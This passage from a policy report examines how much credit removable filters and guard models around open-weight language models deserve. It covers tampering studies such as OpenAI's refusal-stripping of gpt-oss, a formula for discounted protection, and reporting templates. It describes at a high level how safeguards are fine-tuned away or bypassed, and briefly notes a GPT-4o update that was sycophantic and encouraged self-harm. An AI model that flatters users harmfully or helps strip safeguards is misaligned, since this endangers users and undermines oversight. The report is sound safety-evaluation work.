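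*TamperBench* shows how much the strength of the attack can affect results. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist a deliberately weakened attack, cutting the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82. The first result is encouraging for a business worried about a little bad data in its fine-tuning set, but it would badly mislead anyone who expects a determined attacker.

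### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers who publish safety tests of open-weight models usually report how often the released version refuses. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with tampered weights and no wrapper, and the model remained below the company's "High" capability level. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had a computing budget of a million dollars or more but couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using the company's own training methods.

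Removing the refusals was the easy part. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers also gave the model a web browser for the specialised training in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the effect of tampering depended on the task. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the tampered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the tampered model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had made extra training data for that skill. Compared with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had also judged below "High", it scored one point higher on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. On four further tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, it did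 about as well as o3 on average.

On the long-form questions, the same model scored zero with its refusals on and beat the experts after its refusals were removed. A test with refusals on can therefore reveal very little about what a model is able to do.

In cybersecurity, tampering made little difference. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Special training raised its score on professional-level hacking challenges slightly, within the margin of error. None of the models tested could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code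 for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The model's lack of ability limited the harm here, and this is likely to be less of a limit for later models.

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because another open model already came close on most tests. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the researchers also warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level, so they recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

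The test may not have reached the worst case, because the training data was fairly small and the tools were basic. The researchers also didn't add back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight of those as implemented and the ninth, on what qualifies a model as "High", as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how capable the tampered model was, but can't check how far it fell short of OpenAI's thresholds for "High".

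The review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It also wasn't asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or about a company that might retrain the model for legitimate biology and then release the result.

OpenAI's finding applies to one model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace, so developers would need to repeat the test on each more capable model they release.

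## Whether removability should reduce the credit a wrapper gets

Developers who release a wrapper with a model usually want evaluators to count it in the model's favour. A wrapper's credit is how much evaluators lower their estimate of harm because the wrapper exists. An evaluator who gives full credit assumes that everyone keeps the wrapper, and one who gives none assumes that nobody does. Some leading work on open-weight models gives wrappers almost no credit.

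### The argument for no credit

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The worst harms from an open-weight model come from determined actors, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon.
- Determined actors can download the weights and run the model themselves.
- A check that runs on an attacker's own machine does not bind the attacker.
- Therefore, the wrapper prevents none of the worst harms.

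The conclusion covers only the worst harms. To give a wrapper no credit at all, an evaluator also has to assume that lesser harms don't matter to the decision. That assumption is reasonable for a government asking whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, but not for a bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions.

Casper and colleagues use a similar test to set the scope of their survey of open problems. They include a safeguard only if it applies to open-weight releases and users can't trivially disable it. Output filters are their example of a safeguard that fails this test, which rules out content moderation tools and other safety scaffolding. They also leave out ordinary safety fine-tuning, which isn't designed to resist tampering.

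Casper and colleagues excluded external filters when deciding which research problems are specific to open weights. They did not estimate how much harm a filter prevents, so the exclusion does not show that filters are worthless. They say that strategies outside their scope may still be crucial, and that external filters can be "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models".

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai goes further, because it is meant to guide release decisions. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. The developer of a hosted model in the yellow zone can check customers' identities, restrict inputs and outputs, and oversee how people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues argue that none of these measures work once the weights are public. In their view, only the model's safety training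 still counts, and residual risk depends mainly on how well that training withstands later fine-tuning. They recommend full open release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely modifications, including uncensored versions, and a guard model doesn't help a developer meet that condition.

Tse and colleagues slightly overstate their point about safety training. Gaps in a model's knowledge also persist after release if the developer filtered the training data, and elsewhere in the framework they call such filtering one of the most durable defences available. A guard model also keeps working for any deployer who runs it. They cite releasing a safety classifier alongside the weights as an example of best practice, so developers can earn credit for good conduct by publishing a guard without getting a lower estimate of the model's risk.

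*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues call testing only the released version a "key flaw" in earlier evaluations, because determined attackers may modify the model. Both points concern the worst case, and neither implies that a wrapper is useless to a deployer who keeps it.

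### The security principles behind the argument

The premise about the attacker's own machine comes from computer security. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Existing defences mainly kept outsiders out, so they did little against a malicious user with a legitimate account.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that a panel of experts recommended a solution called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user has permission for that kind of use. For example, a user might have permission to read a file but not to change it.

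Anderson required the mechanism that does the checking to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism didn't solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had already broken into it.

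These requirements help explain why the same filter can restrict one person but not another. A shop's customers can't alter its filter, and if they can reach the model only through the shop's application, the filter checks every answer. Someone who runs the model at home can alter the filter or run the model without it.

A guard model with billions of parameters can't meet the requirement for complete testing, because nobody can check its verdict on every possible text. An evaluator who applied Anderson's standard literally would therefore have to reject the guard models on hosted services too. But Anderson wanted to certify that a system is secure, whereas a block rate only describes partial protection. The principles are a good reason to ask who controls a filter, but they don't imply that an imperfect filter deserves no credit.

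MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a closely related mistake, in which a server relies on a program on the user's computer to perform a check meant to protect the server. In one example, the user's program verifies a password and sends a change of address only if the password is correct. The server does not check the password itself, so an attacker who removes that step from the program can change someone else's address.

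MITRE recommends repeating the check on the server. A hosting company that leaves filtering to its customers' software could do the same by running the filter on its own machines, where customers can't remove it. This isn't possible when someone runs a downloaded model at home, because there is no server.

MITRE also says that checks on the user's machine "are still useful". They give honest users feedback about mistakes and save the server a little work. They can also help reveal an attack if the server receives something that the user's program should have rejected. Only the feedback applies to a model running offline, since the other two benefits require a server.

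### Do determined actors cause the worst harms?

For some harms, removability should clearly reduce the credit a wrapper gets. Casper (2025) said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people who generate sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, with few opportunities for content moderation. An optional filter deserves no credit for stopping someone who chooses a model because nobody can impose a filter on it.

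Other serious harms don't involve a determined actor. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the updated model was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. If an open-weight model had the same fault, ordinary users of any service built on it would be among those at risk. Filters on those services could catch some of the harmful answers, and users would have no reason to remove the filters.

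Tse and colleagues note that many products may depend on a small number of open-weight models, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in many products. A fix only reaches deployers who install it. In the meantime, a filter that many deployers already run could reduce the harm if it detects the problem.

Whether determined actors cause the "worst" harms depends on what an evaluator is measuring. They probably account for most of the risk of a single catastrophe, but they may account for much less of the total harm if a model with millions of users occasionally gives vulnerable people dangerous advice.

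### Can determined actors run the model themselves?

Many can, particularly if the model is small. Casper reports that people have fine-tuned about 7,000 models on Hugging Face explicitly to lack safeguards. The largest open-weight models are harder to run.

Running a capable model is getting easier. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes also notes that in February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were available in small versions, with official instructions and compressed copies for running them locally. An evaluator who gives a wrapper credit because few people can run the model should therefore date that judgement and revisit it.

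Developers can test whether an attacker would need to remove the wrapper to cause harm. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, suggests considering each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited connection to a hosted model up to the code and weights. The developer then finds the lowest level at which a red team can reach its harmful goal. If the team succeeds through the hosted service with the wrapper running, an attacker doesn't need the weights. If it succeeds only with the weights and an expensive cluster of chips, the wrapper may still stop attackers who can't get both.

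NIST also recommends estimating how many malicious actors there are, and how motivated and capable they are. This matters because a motivated actor may lack the skill to remove a wrapper, although even unskilled people can avoid it where copies of the model without the wrapper are easy to find.

### Could a check bind someone on their own machine?

Removability should not reduce the credit a wrapper gets on an ordinary computer, because whoever controls the machine can change the software that runs on it. Gomes proposes using hardware to limit that control. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. Through attestation, a chip can provide evidence of what software it is running.

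In principle, a developer could encrypt the weights so that a chip would decrypt them only for a program that includes the wrapper. The owner of the computer could then run the model only with the wrapper. But anyone who got an unencrypted copy could run it on ordinary hardware, so this would not work for models whose weights are already public.

Gomes acknowledges problems with older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has demonstrated methods like these on frontier models. For the open-weight models that people download today, evaluators should accept the premise that a check on an attacker's own machine doesn't constrain the attacker.

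### Three remaining uses

AISI agrees that users can trivially disable external safeguards, but it says these safeguards still protect against accidental harm and harmful use by unsophisticated actors, and that downstream developers can build them into their products.

The case for crediting a removable wrapper is strongest for accidental harm, because the people involved aren't trying to defeat the filter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* argues that responsible developers should prepare for foreseeable accidents as well as deliberate attacks. For example, a business might damage a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A separate guard model is easier to remove than those refusals, but it is unaffected here because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the guard's weights.

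The guard may miss some of the harmful answers the damaged model now gives, and it may hide the damage unless the business also tests the model without the guard. The guard still deserves credit for the harmful answers it stops while running.

A removable wrapper may still protect against unsophisticated actors. If someone asks a chat service for help with something harmful and gives up when a filter blocks the request, the filter has worked, even though a more persistent person could have downloaded the model and run it without the filter. The same may be true of a default-on filter in a program on someone's own computer, if that person doesn't know how to turn it off.

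An opt-in guard can't stop people who never install it. AISI doesn't estimate how many people give up when a filter blocks them, and it describes the ratings in its overview of safeguards as its researchers' best guesses. It also says that two of the most important techniques are curating the training data and auditing models with full access. An evaluator could reasonably give a default-on filter some credit for stopping casual misuse, but should want evidence before giving much credit to an opt-in guard.

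Downstream developers benefit from the tools only if they use them. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an analysis of attacks on open models, advises organisations to consider real-time monitoring, regular red-teaming and guardrails that take account of a whole conversation. Many small companies would struggle to build all of this themselves, and a published guard saves them some of the work.

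### Trained safeguards are removable too

One objection to denying wrappers credit because they can be removed is that the same reasoning would deny credit to almost every other protection, including every safeguard on an open-weight model. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI study found that all 21 open-weight models tested were vulnerable to tampering. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

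The objection is right that the discount should be a matter of degree, but safeguards differ a lot in how hard they are to remove. Leaving out an opt-in guard takes no work, and undoing tamper-resistant fine-tuning may take only minutes. Filtering the training data is much harder to undo, and AISI reports that it can be over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training.

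*Deep Ignorance* (2025) made that comparison using 6.9-billion-parameter models and knowledge relevant to biological threats. The advantage may be smaller for larger models or other kinds of harm. Even so, the result suggests that, against a determined attacker, training a model to refuse is closer in durability to adding a removable filter than to keeping the knowledge out of its training. The biggest difference in durability may therefore not be between wrappers and model-level safeguards.

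An evaluator who gives a wrapper almost no credit against determined attackers should give ordinary refusals little more credit. Casper and colleagues treat the two consistently by leaving both out of their survey. A developer can't fairly dismiss a competitor's filter as removable and then rely on its own model's refusals to show that an open release is safe.

A wrapper can also be more durable than safety training when a company runs the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Gomes describes an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples through OpenAI's service compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. A customer who did this still couldn't remove a filter on OpenAI's servers.

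### What different kinds of credit encourage

Another argument for a heavy discount is that if evaluators reward wrappers that are easy to remove, developers may build those instead of safeguards that are harder to remove. Suppose a developer can build only one of two safeguards: a guard model that cuts harmful answers by 80% in tests, or training-data filtering that cuts them by 60%. If evaluators publish only one score for the complete system, the guard looks better. But if someone runs the model without the wrapper, the guard has no effect, while the filtering might keep most of its effect.

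There is already reason to worry that developers underinvest in the safety of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes methods for building safeguards into these models as early-stage and technically demanding, and warns that developers may underuse them without greater incentives, clearer norms or more support. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices they proposed, and most met none.

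The review measured how developers evaluate models. It didn't examine which safeguards they build, or whether credit for wrappers affects either practice. It still gives evaluators reason not to rely on developers to volunteer the weaknesses of an open release. Evaluators can reduce the incentive problem by requiring separate results for the model with and without its wrapper, so that a strong filter can't offset poor results without it.

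Giving removable wrappers no credit could discourage developers from publishing them. Guard models cost money to train, test and maintain. If publishing one never improves an evaluation, a developer might keep it private or spend the money on something else. This would hurt deployers who want to protect their users, since many deployers can't afford to train their own guard.

It is unclear how much developers respond to this kind of credit. They have other reasons to make guards, including protecting their own services and making their models more attractive to businesses. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, about two months after AISI publicly described external safeguards as trivial to disable. So a developer may publish a guard even when its limits are well known, though one release isn't enough to conclude that credit has no effect.

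Evaluators can also credit a guard as a separate tool, since the same guard can often screen text from many different models. They can reasonably praise a developer for publishing a useful guard, judge it on its own performance, and leave the risk estimate for the model without the guard unchanged.

### Whether the developer or the deployer earns the credit

A wrapper prevents harm only when someone runs it. If OpenAI publishes a guard and a bank installs it, monitors it and pays for the computing power, the bank deserves much of the credit for protecting its customers. OpenAI can take credit for the guard's quality, but the bank makes the decision to keep it running.

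Some industry groups favour dividing responsibility along these lines. The AI Alliance, which represents organisations that support open AI, argued in response to an earlier draft of NIST's guidance that each participant should focus on the risks it is best placed to mitigate, and objected to making developers micromanage what deployers do with their models. On this view, filters are mainly the deployer's job, because the deployer knows its users and controls the software.

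The same principle gives developers a responsibility they can't pass on to deployers. Before release, only the developer can decide what goes into the training data, how to train the model and whether to publish the weights. A model that is dangerous without its wrapper is still dangerous even if some deployers are careful. When someone runs the model without the wrapper to cause harm, there is no separate deployer to take responsibility.

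A developer can influence how many deployers keep a removable wrapper. Turning it on by default, making it small enough to run on ordinary hardware and reducing false alarms should all help. A developer that can show these choices increased the wrapper's use deserves some of the credit. An evaluator adding up the benefits across companies should count each prevented harm once, even if both the developer and the deployer report it.

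Legal responsibility doesn't settle the question. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability rules can make deployers of modified models liable, which gives businesses a reason to keep protections in place. But he also notes that under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing refusals can require too little computing power to meet that threshold. Liability for businesses does little to deter people who misuse a model privately. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as an open question.

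### Which claims need a discount

The same wrapper can deserve full credit for one claim and none for another. The table covers only the discount for removal. Evaluators should still give a claim less credit if people can bypass the wrapper, and should check that the tests reflect the people and requests the wrapper covers.

| Claim | Who runs the model | Discount for removal |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper stops determined actors from using an open-weight model to make biological weapons or sexual abuse images | The actor, or someone who supplies a stripped copy | Full |
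| The wrapper blocks harmful requests on a particular hosted service | A provider that keeps the wrapper on | None |
| The wrapper protects a business's customers from accidental harm | A deployer that demonstrably keeps the wrapper on | None |
| The wrapper reduces accidental harm across all deployments | Many deployers, some of whom leave it out | Partial |
| A default-on wrapper prevents casual misuse | Individuals or hosting companies who may keep the default | Partial |
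| An opt-in wrapper prevents casual misuse by people running the model alone | The users themselves | Close to full, unless the developer can show that they install it |
| The wrapper limits serious misuse of a model that few people can run | A few well-equipped deployers and hosting companies | Partial if they keep the wrapper, and full for actors who can run the model or get access without it |

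A claim that covers only a hosted service should lose no credit for removability, even if the model's weights are also public. If the developer instead claims that the filter prevents people from using the model to make a weapon, that claim should lose all its credit, because anyone the filter stops could download the weights, and those most determined to succeed have the strongest reason to do so.

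When a provider keeps a model's weights private and runs the filter itself, an evaluator need not reduce the filter's credit for the risk that customers will remove it, even if the possible harm is severe. This assumes that the provider keeps the filter on and that nobody steals the weights. The evaluator should reconsider if the provider plans to release the weights later or offers some customers the model without the filter.

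Giving a removable wrapper partial credit requires evidence of how often deployers keep it running. A developer might have records from hosting companies, or a survey showing that most business deployers run the wrapper, but neither would show whether people who use the model privately do. NIST recommends that developers establish evidence of a safeguard's effectiveness before relying on it to prevent misuse. When someone else decides whether the safeguard runs, that evidence includes how often they keep it running. Until a developer can provide this, an evaluator can credit the wrapper in deployments known to use it, but shouldn't assume that it reduces harm elsewhere.

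## Calculating and reporting the discounted protection

An evaluator who gives a wrapper partial credit has to decide how much. Discounted protection, P, is the share of expected harm that a wrapper prevents after accounting for the people who don't run it. The formula for P is a simple model devised for this purpose, not an established standard. It is useful mainly because evaluators have to write down assumptions that a block rate leaves out.

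### Deriving the formula

Start by dividing the model's users into groups that differ in how they treat the wrapper. Each group needs three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **w** is the group's share of the harm we would expect if nobody ran the wrapper. The shares add up to 1.
- **r** is the group's retention rate, the share of its use in which the wrapper is running.
- **e** is the wrapper's block rate against that group.

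Suppose the expected harm without the wrapper is 1,000 units. A group with a share of w causes 1,000 × w of them. The wrapper can only affect the use in which it is running, which accounts for 1,000 × w × r units, and it stops a share e of those. Adding up the groups and dividing by 1,000 gives

P = sum over all groups of (w × r × e)

If everyone keeps the wrapper, P is the average block rate, weighted by harm. If nobody does, P is 0.

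Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a group's w can be very different from its share of users. Ten thousand incidents that each cause 1 unit of harm cause 10,000 units in total. A 1% chance of a single incident that causes a million units has the same expected harm, even if only a handful of people could cause it.

The shares should reflect the model each group would use, which is usually the original for a shop's customers and the tampered version for someone who would strip out the refusals first. The four-cell test measures how often each version complies without the wrapper, but the evaluator still has to estimate how many harmful requests each group makes and how severe the results would be.

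The formula also assumes that harm is spread evenly across a group's use. If a group runs the wrapper for 90% of its requests but half of its harm comes from the other 10%, setting r to 0.9 would overstate the wrapper's protection. The evaluator should instead split the group in two, with an r of 1 for the requests that go through the wrapper and 0 for the rest, and assign half of the original w to each part.

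### A worked example

Take an invented wrapper that blocks 80% of harmful answers while it is running:

| Group | w | r | e | w × r × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of careful deployers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| Users of careless deployers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Lone malicious users | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.456 |

The wrapper prevents 45.6% of the expected harm, so 544 of every 1,000 units remain. Someone who saw only the 80% block rate would expect 200 to remain.

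Now suppose that lone malicious users account for 90% of the expected harm and the other two groups for 5% each. The wrapper and the retention rates are the same, but P falls to 0.052 (0.036 from the careful deployers' users and 0.016 from the careless deployers').

The first set of shares might suit an everyday harm such as bad medical advice, and the second might suit help with biological weapons. An evaluator should therefore calculate P separately for each kind of harm. A single figure for both would give too little information to a hospital concerned about its patients or a government concerned about weapons.

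P can also fall after release without any change to the wrapper. For example, someone might publish a stripped copy of the model that many careless deployers prefer because it refuses less. If the retention rate among careless deployers drops from 0.4 to 0.1, P falls from 0.456 to 0.384 under the first set of shares. A developer who repeated the original test would still measure a block rate of 80%.

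P is a share of the harm expected without the wrapper, so it doesn't show how large that harm is. The total rises if the stripped copy also lacks the model's refusals. A very dangerous model whose wrapper has a P of 0.5 can do far more harm than a harmless model with no wrapper, so evaluators should always report P next to the results for the stripped model.

### What would raise P

In the first example, a perfect filter would raise P only to 0.57, because the wrapper isn't running for 43% of the harm. Raising the block rate from 80% to 90% would increase P from 0.456 to 0.513. Doubling the careless deployers' retention rate to 0.8 would increase it to 0.552, almost as much as making the filter perfect. A developer might therefore prevent more harm by making a filter smaller and less annoying than by making it more accurate.

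The two goals can conflict. Suppose the developer makes the filter stricter, which raises the block rate to 90% but causes more false alarms. If retention falls to 0.8 among careful deployers and 0.2 among careless ones, P drops to 0.414, so the new filter would prevent less harm even though it would do better on a benchmark.

With the second set of shares, even a perfect filter would reach a P of only 0.065. More work on the filter would be nearly useless against that kind of harm, so the developer would do better to work on the weights or reconsider the release.

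### Where the formula goes wrong

The biggest practical problem is that developers rarely know r. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking how people use open-weight models among the main obstacles to managing the models' risks. Tse and colleagues suggest gathering indirect evidence by studying patterns of abuse on similar hosted models and monitoring modified copies that people post publicly. This evidence could improve an estimate of w or show that a stripped copy is spreading, but it wouldn't show whether a company that runs the model privately has left its filter on.

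Evaluators can at least avoid using one retention rate for everyone, since an average across casual users and determined attackers would describe neither group.

A second problem is that the formula treats blocked harm as prevented harm, although a blocked user can switch to a copy without the wrapper. Such copies are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that...*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

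An evaluator can account for this by adding a term, m, for the share of blocked harm that happens anyway because the person goes elsewhere:

P = sum over all groups of (w × r × e × (1 − m))

If m is 0.25 for users of careful deployers and 0 for everyone else, P in the first example falls from 0.456 to 0.366. For accidental harm, m should be close to 0, since people who receive dangerous advice by accident won't go looking for it after a filter blocks it. For someone planning a crime, m could be high. Nobody appears to have measured m for open-weight models, so evaluators should treat any value as a guess.

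The block rate also depends on who is trying to get past the wrapper. The example uses 0.8 for every group, but a filter that stops 80% of accidental harm may stop much less when users rephrase their requests and try again. Many users of careful deployers might be hostile, and if e were 0.5 for that group, P would be 0.321. The evaluator should take each group's block rate from a test that imitates that group.

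Publishing weights may also lower the block rate on hosted services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A developer that publishes one model and hosts a similar one should therefore repeat its bypass tests on the hosted model, using testers who have studied the published one.

Finally, P is an average, which can mislead when a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If a wrapper with a P of 0.456 cuts each person's chance to 5.4%, the chance of a disaster is still 67%. Each person's chance falls by almost half, but the chance of a disaster falls by only about a quarter because a single success is enough to cause it.

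The real result would probably be worse than this, because the calculation applies the same reduction to everyone. The people most likely to cause a disaster are also the most likely to leave the wrapper out, so it wouldn't reduce their chances of causing one at all. For harms of this kind, evaluators should set P aside and assess what a capable attacker could do with the stripped model.

### How to report a range

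A developer who reports a P of 0.456 implies a level of precision that nobody has. It is better to give a low and a high value for each input and work out P at both ends. Suppose the evaluator in the first example settles on these ranges:

| Input | Low to high | P if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate for all groups | 0.6 to 0.85 | 0.34 to 0.48 |
| Retention among careless deployers | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
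| Retention among careful deployers | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| All three together | | 0.26 to 0.56 |

The last column shows where better evidence would help most. Here, a stronger bypass test would narrow the range slightly more than a survey of careless deployers would, and much more than a survey of careful ones.

The harm shares have to add up to 1, so the evaluator can't set them all low or all high. The simplest solution is to calculate a separate range for each plausible set of shares. If lone malicious users cause 90% of the harm, the same inputs give a P of 0.03 to 0.07. This range doesn't overlap with the first one, so better evidence about retention or block rates within these limits couldn't make up for a wrong assumption about who causes the harm.

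The range of 0.26 to 0.56 is a pair of bounds, not a statistical confidence interval. The lower bound uses the least favorable value for every input, and the upper bound uses the most favorable. The upper bound may be unattainable if a stricter filter leads more deployers to remove it, because the highest block rate and the highest retention rate would then never occur together. An evaluator with good data could give each input a probability distribution and simulate thousands of combinations, but if the inputs are guesses, the simulation will make the estimate look more rigorous without making it more reliable.

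When there is no evidence about a group's retention, the evaluator can calculate P with r set to 0 and then to 1. If careless deployers' retention is unknown and the other inputs keep their original values, P is between 0.36 and 0.60.

It also helps to work backwards from the claim. Suppose the developer says the wrapper halves expected harm. With the other inputs unchanged, this is true only if the wrapper runs during at least 58% of careless deployers' use. Readers may find it easier to judge whether 58% is plausible than to judge the claim itself.

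### A report template

A report on a removable wrapper needs five entries. The example again uses the invented wrapper, with the compliance figures from the four-cell test.

| Entry | What to include | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Versions and date, every protective part, which parts are on by default, and what each monitor reads | Model version 1.0 with an output filter, on by default, tested in November 2026. The filter reads final answers but not the model's reasoning. |
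| Results with and without the wrapper | Harmful compliance for the original and tampered weights, false alarms, attempts per request, and how the testers tampered with the model | Original weights: 6% with the wrapper, 30% without. Tampered weights: 18% and 90%. False alarms: 1%. Ten attempts per request. Testers fine-tuned the model for two hours at a cost of $40. |
| Removal measures | All seven measures for each part | Skill 1; 5 minutes; saves money; 100% complete; no loss of function; detectability 0 in private use and 1 on a public service; reuse 2 |
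| Assumed actors | Each group's w, r and e, with the evidence for them | Careful deployers' users: w 0.5, r 0.8 to 0.95 (survey). Careless deployers' users: w 0.3, r 0.1 to 0.6 (guess). Lone malicious users: w 0.2, r 0. Block rate: 0.6 to 0.85. |
| Range for P | One range for each kind of harm, and what would change it | 0.26 to 0.56 for everyday harms and 0.03 to 0.07 for weapons. Recalculate if a stripped copy becomes popular. |

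The report should describe the assumed actors in as much detail as the test results, because readers are most likely to disagree about the actors. A reader who thinks the developer has underestimated the share of malicious users can then substitute their own shares and recalculate P, which they couldn't do if the report gave only the final range.

For the configuration, Tse and colleagues recommend that model cards disclose whether a model uses extended internal reasoning, whether monitors inspect all of that reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. A filter that reads only answers could miss harmful plans in the model's reasoning if the answer looks innocent.

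Tampering effort is hard to describe because researchers haven't settled on a unit. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, training steps, compute and effort as possible measures. They also note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a large step count can sound more reassuring than it should. Developers should therefore report time and money along with any technical measure.

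The report should also state when its results expire. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts after a material change to the model's training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or release method. For a wrapper, a new version of the filter or a change to its default setting should also trigger a retest.

Most people will read only a sentence or two of such a report. A fair summary would be: "The filter stops 80% of harmful answers in our tests. We estimate that it prevents 26% to 56% of everyday harm across all deployments, and very little deliberate misuse by people who run the model themselves."

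### What developers report now

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers parts of the template well. It doesn't count protections that don't come with the download, as its name ("model card") and its warning about extra safeguards show. It reports results for the released models and for tampered versions of the larger one, and it describes the assumed attacker.

Those results cover the model without a wrapper. The card has no block rate for a filter and no estimate of how many deployers would add one. This is reasonable, since OpenAI wasn't claiming that a filter made gpt-oss safe. A developer who does make such a claim has to provide both figures.

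Retention matters even when deployers mean well. OpenAI deliberately didn't train the models to keep unsafe content out of their written reasoning, because that kind of training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. The reasoning may therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's content standards, and in the card OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users. A deployer who skips this step exposes users to text that OpenAI expected deployers to screen.

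The card also reports that three groups of outside reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations about the tampering tests. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added training data, tried stronger tools and clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources.

Few other developers had published anything comparable by late 2025. Using Hugging Face download figures from 15 October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a foundation model that year, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model. Only gpt-oss had a reported tampering test. The documentation for six of the ten models mentioned curating training data for safety, sometimes in three sentences or fewer. None of the ten had documentation that mentioned training the model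 to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies after release.

The researchers also checked several image and video models that other studies had linked to deepfakes. The documents for two of these, FLUX and Wan, mentioned safety-related data curation, but no model's documents reported a tampering test.

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the survey recorded how extensively the documents covered each subject, not how good the work was. But an unpublished test is of little use to someone assessing a wrapper.

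Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, all included in the survey, have released guard models. An evaluator could find benchmark results for these guards but no tampering results in the documents for the companies' main models. The evaluator would then know something about the wrapper's block rate but much less about what happens when the wrapper is removed.

Practice has changed somewhat since then. In July 2026, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* set out the company's approach to open releases, which includes safety testing, staged release and support for people who defend against misuse. The following month, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and wider access and an API followed. Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Both developers chose to publicise their methods,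 so these examples don't show that most developers now release models this way.

### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Many developers of open-weight models therefore fall outside it, but its wording is a useful comparison for the template.

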